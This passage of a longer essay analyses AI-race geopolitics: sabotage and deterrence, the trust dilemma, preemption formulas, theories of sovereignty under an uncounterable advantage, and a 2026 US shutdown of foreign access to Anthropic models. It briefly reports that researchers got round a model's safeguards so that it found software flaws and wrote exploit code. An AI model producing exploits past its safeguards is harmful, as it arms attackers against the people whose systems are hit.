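States would also struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line, because little of what happens inside a data centre is visible from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else until the other side let inspectors in, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of coercion.

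Sabotage might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Software attacks are limited too, because developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still depend on enormous buildings and a fragile supply of chips, which a powerful state could block for months or years.

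In exercises that MIRI's author has taken part in, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. MIRI takes this as a weakness of the theory, but delay might be enough to let a close follower catch up. If sabotage halved the speed of American progress while Chinese progress continued as before, a seven-month American lead would disappear in 14 months. If the United States then slowed China equally, the lead would stop shrinking. Delay would do little for a country many years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

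Attacks could also lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger comes from the race itself, and that starting with small attacks would let each side show where its limits are.

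That reply doesn't explain how covert sabotage could also serve as a warning. Covert sabotage works best if the victim thinks its training run failed by accident, but then the victim gets no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a project can fail whether or not its owner knows who was responsible. But to give a warning, the attacker has to reveal itself, and the victim can then retaliate.

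Rivals alarmed by a lead therefore seem likely to turn to spying, theft and quiet sabotage, and much less likely to launch missiles at American or Chinese data centres. Whether the quieter methods would be enough depends on how fast the leader is moving. Even a perfect standoff between two superpowers would leave both far ahead of every other country. The country in the naval base example could not sabotage either of them on a useful scale, and neither superpower would have much reason to start a crisis on its behalf.

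### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for such a race undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. But if both are true, China also understands that an American project could give the United States this advantage, and may attack the project.

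Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If China can spy on the US project, it can steal enough to keep up, and the United States gains little. If China can't spy on it, it has more reason to attack. China might not attack if it thought it could still win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

A project that survived these dangers might still lose control of an AI that could defeat every army on Earth. Losing control is more likely when progress is very fast. If the project kept control, the few people who commanded the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over others. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

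Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their made-up example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back scores 10*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

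With these scores, even slight trust is enough to make holding back the better choice. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did. The argument therefore depends on victory being so dangerous that a state would rather coexist with its rival than win. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think so, but a president who was confident of controlling the AI might disagree. A government might also believe that its rivals had not yet understood the stakes and so would not react, though that would be hard to believe for long about a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

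### How sure does an attacker have to be?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, using a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. The attack succeeds with probability *p* and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*, and the attack costs *I* either way. On average, attacking is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. For the attacker to break even, the prize has to be

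*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

If the attack costs 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success | Prize that would justify attacking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 77% | 312 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |

In the earlier example with ten submarines and 1,120 interceptors, the attacker has a 77% chance of escaping any nuclear explosion. If that chance were 50%, only an enormous prize could justify the attack, but at 99% a modest one would be enough, even though retaliation would be just as terrible if the attack failed. Technology that makes a first strike more reliable can therefore weaken deterrence without reducing the damage each surviving warhead would do.

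This formula applies only if a state considers waiting safe, and a state facing a commitment problem would not. Suppose a government expects to lose 500 by waiting, because its rival will soon dominate it. Subtracting that loss from the formula's numerator lowers the prize needed to justify an attack at even odds from 1,020 to 20. A frightened government might therefore attack with a 50% chance of success for a prize that would tempt a secure government only if its chance were 99%.

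Tan then argues that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain an AI race the way fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attack. In this part of the model, both states suffer the damage if the first to deploy AGI fails to control it. Suppose that state has an even chance of keeping control, and the prize is worth 100. The state that deploys expects to lose 460 (500 from the risk of disaster and 10 in costs, minus an expected gain of 50). The state that waits while its rival deploys expects to lose 500. Deploying is therefore slightly less bad than waiting, and a larger disaster wouldn't change that, because it would add the same amount to both expected losses. With these numbers, a state would deploy for any prize above 20, but it would expect a net loss unless the prize was above 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

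The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If the rival might also wait, and nothing bad happens when both wait, the expected loss from waiting is 500 times the chance that the rival deploys. Deploying first is then better only if that chance is above 92%. This is the trust dilemma with different numbers. Tan assumes the race is already under way and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can choose restraint before the race begins.

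Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, AI will spread even faster than earlier weapons did, so the competition will have no end point and a temporary lead will bring little reward. In Tan's model, if the second state got 40% of the benefits, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 20 to 100. The model also assumes that the second state cannot sabotage the first or credibly retaliate afterwards, and the claim of an uncounterable advantage is weakest on these points.

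The model's assumption that each government may think its own AI project is the safer one seems uncomfortably realistic. If a government believes its project is five percentage points more likely than its rival's to stay under control, and the harm from a disaster is set at 1,000, that belief adds 50 to the value of going first. For a government with this belief, a worse disaster makes racing more attractive, and both sides can feel responsible for getting there first.

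### When the fear is mistaken

All these calculations depend on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to become unbeatable has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Mistakes are likely, because a state's AI capability is much harder to measure than its stock of aircraft or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments could disagree about who was ahead, and might both go to war expecting to win.

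Fearon himself doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the measures a nuclear power might take to protect its weapons. His essay and Weisiger's both appear in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues reply that states that fear a disarming strike could be quick to attack in a crisis, even if their fear is unjustified.

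False beliefs about weapons helped to start the Iraq war. The United States invaded in 2003, saying it had to remove weapons of mass destruction before Iraq could use them or pass them on. American inspectors later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Fears of a rival's lead have also driven arms races. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, but the supposed missile gap had already helped justify a large American build-up. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built more than 1,000 long-range missiles of its own.

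Fear of a surprise attack can also put forces on alert. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began looking worldwide for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. It used a computer program that scored Soviet power relative to that of the United States, which was set at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, and analysts regarded anything below 40 as dangerous. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, weeks after the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. NATO was not planning an attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

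Americans who predict AI dominance may encourage similar fears. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope in 2024 that democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and achieve an "eternal 1991". The phrase may suggest a peaceful world after the Cold War to an American reader, but 1991 was also the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely but also leaves them less prepared if they are wrong. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. They warn, however, that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that would never start a war over a data centre might still refuse to back down over Taiwan if it thought its future depended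 on those chips.

A state can reduce the danger without knowing which forecasts are right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, however quickly AGI arrives. In the formula, these measures lower the loss a state expects from waiting. If that loss fell from 500 to 100, the prize needed to justify attacking at even odds would rise from 20 to 820.

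## What is sovereignty, and does it survive a threat that cannot be answered?

Suppose no rival acts in time, and the leading state gains an advantage that some other country cannot counter. The country in the naval base example still has its courts, its parliament and its seat at the United Nations. But its ministers know that the leader could black out their cities or land an army whenever it liked. A short argument leads to the conclusion that the country has already lost its sovereignty:

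1. A state is sovereign only if it can refuse other states' demands.
2. A state exposed to an uncounterable advantage cannot refuse the demands of the state that holds it.
3. The exposed state is therefore not sovereign.

The second premise needs revising, because a government can always refuse and take the consequences, and many have. A more accurate premise is that the exposed state cannot count on surviving the leader's response if it refuses. This revised premise is close to the definition of an uncounterable advantage, so most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Lawyers usually treat sovereignty as a status, many political scientists treat it as an ability, and some philosophers care more about a kind of freedom.

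### Equal in law, whatever their strength

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant," and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. International lawyers treat this passage as a major statement of sovereign equality, the doctrine that states have the same legal standing whatever their territory, population or wealth (Lee 2023, *Vattel & Bodin*).

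Vattel held that a weak state could accept a strong one's protection on unequal terms and remain sovereign, provided it kept the right to govern itself. It could even pay tribute. He thought this was an admission of weakness that reduced the state's dignity but left its sovereignty intact.

His doctrine is now part of the UN Charter. In *Chapter I*, Article 2(1) affirms the sovereign equality of all members, and Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against any state's territory or political independence.

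In a 1928 dispute over the island of Palmas, the arbitrator wrote that sovereignty between states "signifies independence", a definition that the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes as widely accepted. This definition would support the first premise if independence meant an ability, but lawyers generally mean independence in law. When Austria planned a customs union with Germany in 1931, the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti explained that a state stays independent unless another state has legal authority over it, however much it depends on others in practice. By this standard, a military advantage that other states cannot counter does not end their independence, because it gives its owner a great deal of power over them but no legal authority.

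Legal sovereignty, a state's recognised status as an equal and independent member of the international order, can survive even conquest. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them that August. The United States and many other Western governments never recognised the annexation, and in 1991 the three countries regained their independence as the same states, not as new ones. Their legal status had preserved their claim to independence, but it had not protected the roughly 90,000 people whom Soviet authorities deported from the three countries in March 1949.

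If sovereignty means legal status, the first premise is false, because a state can lose all power to refuse and still be legally sovereign.

### What the law forbids the stronger state to do

Legal status also brings rights against stronger states. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's ports. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The judges held that every state may choose its own political and economic system and foreign policy, and that another state breaks the law if it uses coercion to influence those choices. They called coercion "the very essence" of unlawful intervention. They also cited a 1949 judgment in which the Court rejected a claimed right of intervention, partly because only the most powerful states could use it.

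The United States complained that Nicaragua was building too large an army. In 1986 the International Court of Justice answered that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has agreed to one, and that this holds for all states without exception. The principle protected a small country in that case, but it would also protect a leading AI power, which could build an uncounterable advantage without breaking any general rule of international law.

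Using the advantage as a threat, however, can be illegal. In an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) explained that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat of it. The judges gave the examples of threatening force to obtain territory or to make a state follow a particular political or economic path. Threatening a blackout to obtain a naval base would probably also be illegal, if the blackout were severe enough to count as force. But the ambassador in the earlier example never makes an explicit threat. He offers help with the grid and then mentions the base, so a court would have to decide whether he meant it as a threat.

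Some governments had argued that possessing nuclear weapons was itself an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that possession can suggest a readiness to use them, but held that whether it is lawful depends on the use the owner intends. A state could therefore say nothing about an advantage that others cannot counter and break no rule, even if they changed their policies because of it.

The same opinion affects states less equally than Vattel's doctrine does. The judges affirmed every state's right to survival but could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on that point, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. A nuclear-armed state may therefore have a last resort that the law does not clearly forbid, while a state without such weapons may have no means of exercising the same right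 to survive.

If the threatened country signs the lease anyway, it can later argue that the lease is void. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. This reversed a much older view. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep to it, and before the First World War most lawyers considered treaties imposed by force valid.

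Article 52 leaves gaps that a state with advanced AI could use. During the negotiations, 19 states wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too, but Western governments objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Proof is also difficult. In a fishing dispute that reached the Court in the 1970s, Iceland complained that it had made a 1961 agreement with Britain after the Royal Navy had used force to oppose its fishing limits. The judges agreed that a threat of force makes a treaty void, but dismissed the complaint as vague and unsupported by evidence. A government whose grid had failed for reasons its engineers could not trace would find it even harder to prove its case.

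Winning in court may change little. The United States took no part in the main stage of the Nicaragua case and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped its claim for compensation. The judgment gave other governments a clear reason to condemn what the United States had done, but it could not make the United States pay.

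### Hidden access to another country's networks

A state with a lead in AI could gain hidden access to the power grids of dozens of countries long before it attacked anyone. Governments disagree about whether such an intrusion would violate sovereignty if it caused no damage.

Britain takes the narrowest view. Just Security's *United Kingdom Atty General's Speech on International Law and Cyber* reported that Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that no rule against violating sovereignty applies in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention. A later attorney general, Suella Braverman, repeated this in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* but defined coercion broadly. Her definition includes depriving a state of control over matters it is entitled to decide, even if it was not forced into any particular act. Her examples include cutting off electricity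 to homes and hospitals. She does not count ordinary spying as coercive, so secretly gaining access to a power grid might break no rule.

Most of Britain's allies go further and treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, which found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position by early 2026, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most would probably consider the rule broken if an operation caused substantial harm, but not if its effects were negligible. The African Union (2024) rejected any minimum level of harm on behalf of its 55 members. Its common position treats unauthorised access to a foreign state's systems as unlawful even if it does no harm.

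| Position | Hidden access to a grid, with no effects | A nationwide blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably no breach | Unlawful if coercive |
| Most NATO allies | Probably no breach | Unlawful |
| African Union | Unlawful | Unlawful |

These governments would therefore mostly agree about the attack but disagree about the preparations for it. Wheatley (2023) notes in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning* that treating sovereignty as a rule is attractive partly because a victim does not have to prove coercion. Under the African Union's position, a country that found an intruder in its grid could complain before anyone had demanded anything.

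A state wronged by another may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law allows in order to stop the wrongdoing. This right helps little if the state has no effective way to respond. Braverman acknowledged that some countries cannot respond alone and suggested that governments consider how the law might let others help them. A vulnerable state would gain more from a clear rule on when others may help it than from a broader definition of sovereignty.

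### Protection in exchange for obedience

Legal rules depend on states to uphold them. John Herz, a German-born political scientist who fled the Nazis, wrote in 1939 that international law assumes states exist, but that their existence depends on relations of power that could end it at any time. *John H. Herz* (Stirk, 2005) traces this sense of fragility through his later work. This view leads to a different theory, in which sovereignty is an ability that a state can lose without any change in its legal status.

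Hobbes gives this theory its clearest foundation. In *Leviathan*, written in the aftermath of the English Civil War, he argued that people submit to a sovereign for safety and owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. He also set a minimum size for a political community. A large family is not properly a commonwealth, he wrote, unless it is strong enough "not to be subdued without the hazard of war". If a group is plainly too weak to defend itself, each member may flee or surrender as they think best.

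This passage supports the first premise better than anything in the legal texts does. An uncounterable advantage removes the hazard of war for the state that has it. On a literal reading, then, a country exposed to that advantage is no longer a commonwealth, and its citizens may make their own terms with the leading state.

But the literal reading goes too far. The exposed government still protects its citizens from criminals, civil war and every state except one, and those include most of the dangers Hobbes feared. Its citizens would be foolish to abandon a working government because a distant power could overthrow it, at least until that power tried. Losing protection against one attacker is serious, but it does not end the state.

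Herz applied a similar idea to the history of weapons in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), arguing that the modern state owed its success to the protection it offered. Once gunpowder could break castle walls, local lords could no longer defend their people, and larger states with fortified frontiers took over. These states had what Herz called a "hard shell". Blockades, propaganda and bombers weakened this shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. Since frontiers could no longer keep an attacker out, he expected the territorial state to decline.

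In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) withdrew part of his earlier argument. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality". Dozens of colonies had become states, citizens were strongly attached to them, and nuclear weapons were so destructive that their owners could hardly use them.

Herz's revision shows that a state can lose its protective shell and carry on. But one of his reasons may not apply to AI. Small states were left alone partly because nuclear weapons are useless for small purposes, while an AI-enabled attack could range from spoiling a harvest forecast to an invasion. If attackers can use their power easily and in measured amounts, Herz's 1957 argument becomes stronger again. It would be harder for new weapons to remove the other main support for his revision, citizens' loyalty to their states.

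In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that people talk past each other about sovereignty because they use the word for four different things. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. "Westphalian" sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from a country's political authority. Domestic sovereignty is a government's effective control within its borders, and interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses them. A state can have one kind without another. Taiwan, for instance, governs itself but has little formal recognition.

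An unused threat does not change a country's international recognition or its government's control at home. If the leading state can read the country's messages and enter its networks at will, the country has already lost some control over what crosses its borders. It loses its Westphalian sovereignty when the leading state starts to decide who may be a minister or what a law must contain.

In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, Krasner argues that governments have long praised the rule against interference and often broken it when that suited them. In 1878, for example, the great powers would recognise Romania and Serbia as independent only if they granted religious equality. He also distinguishes coercion, in which a weaker government can refuse a demand but will suffer for it, from imposition, in which it must accept or fall. An uncounterable military advantage could turn coercion into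 imposition, and this may be the best description of what it would change.

Recognition can also keep a state in existence when it has almost no power. Robert Jackson's *Quasi-States* (1990) examines the countries that became independent after the Second World War, many of them in Africa. It distinguishes "negative" sovereignty, a legal right to be left alone, from "positive" sovereignty, the means to govern and provide for a population. Chad had no effective national government for part of the early 1980s, yet it kept its borders and its UN seat. In earlier centuries a stronger neighbour might well have absorbed it.

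Jackson's cases show that a state can survive without capacity, which counts against a strict reading of Hobbes. They are less reassuring for a country exposed to a leading AI power. Chad survived because other states, including the strongest, upheld the rules that protected it. This kind of protection is weakest when the threat comes from one of the states that provide it.

The original argument is much stronger if it is about effective independence, a state's actual ability to make its own decisions and refuse others' demands. Its first premise is then true almost by definition. But effective independence comes in degrees. A country might lose the ability to decide for itself about a naval base but still control its schools, taxes and most of its laws.

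### Domination by a state that leaves others alone

The leading state might never make any demands, and on Krasner's account other states would then lose little sovereignty. The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master allows it, so Pettit concludes that he is not free. For Pettit, domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used.

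Pettit later extended the idea from persons to peoples. Citizens control their lives partly by controlling their government. If a foreign state can overrule that government whenever it wishes, their votes decide only what the foreign state is willing to leave to them. Pettit's test for relations between countries is whether their representatives can speak to each other as equals, without having to flatter or watch their words.

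His account explains a loss that the other theories can miss. A government that fears a demand may drop a policy before anyone objects to it, leaving no threat, treaty or intervention for a court to examine. Studies of past crises also miss this kind of obedience.

In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), the philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant strong and clever enough to rule his whole community, but who dislikes company and goes to live in a cave in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant hardly reduces his neighbours' freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. On this view, the exposed country should consider how likely an attack or a demand is, because the mere ability to make one matters little.

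Kramer's point is strong when applied to a hermit but weaker when applied to a government, because governments change. An American president could have seven or eight successors in 30 years. Suppose the leading state has a 2% chance each year of making a demand that the exposed country would hate to accept. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one such demand over 30 years is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Even someone who cares only about probabilities therefore has reason to worry about an unchecked power, unless something makes the leading state's restraint permanent.

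A different objection is that Pettit's definition makes nobody free. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that enough neighbours acting together could overpower any person. The same is true of states, since even the United States might lose to everyone else combined. Defenders can answer that a coalition nobody has formed has no will or plans, so it does not yet dominate anyone. On this view, the number of powerful states matters, because ten strong states that would have to agree before overrunning a small one dominate it much less than one state that can decide alone.

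International law has an idea related to Pettit's philosophical theory. Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and pursue its own development. The UN's two 1966 human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, open with the same article, under which all peoples have this right and exercise it "freely". The article also forbids depriving a people of its own means of subsistence, which seems to rule out cutting off a country's power and ports to starve it into agreement.

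The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, so a people can lose it while their state remains legally sovereign. This might happen if the state leading in AI installed an obedient government in another country. A vote would not be enough to show that the people had consented. In July 1940, with Soviet troops already in place, voters in the Baltic states could choose only from a single approved list, and the new parliaments then asked to join the Soviet Union.

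### What Melos and Finland lost

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had stayed out of its empire. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. They told the Melians that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", and that Melos could either keep its land and pay tribute or be destroyed. The Melians proposed neutrality. The Athenians replied that a neutral Melos would harm Athens more than a hostile one, because their subjects would see its neutrality as a sign of Athenian weakness.

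The Melians refused to submit, hoping for help from Sparta that never came. After a siege of several months they surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers. Athens lost the wider war 12 years later, and the Spartan commander Lysander returned the surviving Melians to their island.

Athens's advantage over Melos met every part of the test for an uncounterable advantage. The Melians could not stop the attack or hurt Athens, and they had no time to adapt. They could still refuse to submit, which is why the second premise had to be revised. Athens hardly needed the island's tribute, but it insisted on submission so that others would keep obeying. That motive should also worry anyone who expects a dominant state to leave small countries alone.

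Finland faced a much stronger neighbour and fared better than Estonia. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from several countries on its border. Estonia agreed in a treaty that promised to respect its sovereign rights, and nine months later Soviet forces occupied the whole country. Finland refused and fought. It lost about a tenth of its territory in that war and a second one, in which it fought alongside Germany, but the Soviet army never occupied the country.

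The armistice of September 1944 required Finland to pay reparations worth $300 million and to lease the Soviet Union a naval base for 50 years at Porkkala, within artillery range of Helsinki. A peace treaty in 1947 limited Finland's army to 34,400 men. That year Finland declined American aid under the Marshall Plan because the Soviet government disapproved. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised to resist if Germany or a German ally attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if both sides agreed it was necessary.

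Finland kept its elections, courts and market economy. But in 1958 a coalition government resigned after the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and froze trade talks. In 1961 a Soviet note proposed military consultations, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew from the coming election. Finnish publishers avoided some books that might offend Moscow, including Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, whose first Finnish edition came out in Sweden. The theories differ on how much of this was a loss of sovereignty.

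| Account | Melos, had it agreed to pay tribute | Finland during the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status (Vattel) | Kept, because a tributary can still be sovereign | Kept |
| Protection (Hobbes) | Lost, because Athens could take the island at little risk | Weakened, because an invasion would have been costly |
| Exclusion of outsiders (Krasner) | Lost if Athens also chose its rulers | Breached in 1958 and 1961 |
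| Freedom from domination (Pettit) | Lost | Much reduced |
| Self-determination | Lost, because its people could not choose their status freely | Mostly kept at home, restricted abroad |

Legal status is the same in both columns, so it is a poor guide to how a country is faring. The row for Pettit may overstate how similar the two cases are, because Finland had ways of making Soviet pressure risky. Its army had stopped a major Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944, and officers then hid weapons around the country for a guerrilla war. Soviet leaders also had to consider that an invasion might push neutral Sweden into NATO.

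These limits allowed Finland to recover. The Soviet Union returned Porkkala in 1956, nearly four decades early, and Finland joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in 2023. A country facing an advantage that no one could counter would start from a worse position than Finland's. The Melians recovered their island only because another power defeated Athens.

### The countries without nuclear weapons

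The 184 UN members without nuclear weapons are within range of nuclear weapons that they can neither intercept nor answer in kind. Yet governments, lawyers and their own citizens still call them sovereign. If a threat that a state could not counter were enough to end its sovereignty, hardly any country would have been sovereign since the early Cold War, and the word would have lost most of its use.

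These states are sovereign in more than name. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 to reject a treaty that would have extended the American lease on the Subic Bay naval base. The Philippines could not have stopped American forces, and with the Soviet Union falling apart, no other country was going to defend it. The United States nevertheless left the base in November 1992.

Pettit could reply that the Philippines succeeded because the United States let it. That is true, and the base was also worth less to the Americans after the Cold War. But if a country can live under such power for decades and decide nearly everything for itself, then exposure alone harms it less than the word "domination" suggests. The objection refutes any claim that an unanswerable threat ends sovereignty by itself.

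In a more careful version of the argument, at least three things kept the threat to non-nuclear states in check: rivalry between great powers, norms against conquest and nuclear use, and alliances. If one state had an advantage that no other state could counter, rivalry would no longer restrain it, and the norms and alliances might depend on that rivalry.

The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how rivalry between powerful states could help protect a weaker one. Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, invaded Egypt with France and Israel. Egypt could not have driven them out, but the United States put pressure on the pound, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene, and the invaders withdrew. If one state had outgrown all its rivals, nobody could force it to withdraw in this way.

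But rivalry did not protect everyone. That same autumn Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene because it feared a wider war. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that states between two rivals had been especially likely to disappear since 1816, because each rival feared the other would take them first. A single dominant power would have less reason to seize a country just to keep it from a rival. The loss of rivalry would hurt countries that play one great power off against another, but it might spare some that now lie between two of them.

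Fazal also found that violent conquest of whole states almost stopped after 1945, and attributed much of this to a norm against it that the United States promoted. Such a norm can outlast the balance of power for a while, because a state that breaks it loses trust and trading partners. A large coalition enforced the norm by reversing Iraq's 1990 annexation of Kuwait. But the strongest state led that coalition, and no coalition could have enforced the norm against that state if it had held an uncounterable advantage. The taboo on nuclear weapons would help even less, since it arose from horror at weapons that destroy whole cities, and a power cut or a precise drone strike does not cause the same revulsion.

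The usual list of protections for sovereignty leaves out the expectation that nuclear powers would not use their weapons over everyday disputes. Countries could therefore ignore those weapons when they argued about bases, fish or tariffs. They could not count on the same restraint from a leader in AI, although its threats might still not make them obey.

Herz considered a world under one dominant power as early as 1939. According to Stirk, he expected such a world to have its own relations of domination and thought some people would prefer the anarchy they knew. Alliances would not easily solve the problem. An ally that the leader could also defeat would offer little protection. An alliance with the leader would protect a country from everyone else but make it depend on the leader's goodwill and, increasingly, on the leader's AI.

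## Does relying on an ally's AI protect a state or make it dependent?

Most countries have no AI close to the best, so their quickest defence against a hostile state that has such AI is to use an ally's. But the ally can withdraw access. In June 2026 the American government cut off every foreign user of two leading models at once, without warning its allies.

### The shutdown of June 2026

At first only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic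 brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026)).

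The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign users, who could still get it from models the order did not cover.

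Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Union raised the matter with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug any infrastructure they control (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026).

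Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch". The law professor Théodore Christakis replied in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right, since the order singled out no ally and Americans lost access too. But a hospital that loses a tool it depends on suffers the same harm whether or not the other government intended it.

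Access came back in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a few partners, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. Foreign governments had no part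 in this agreement and gained no rights under it.

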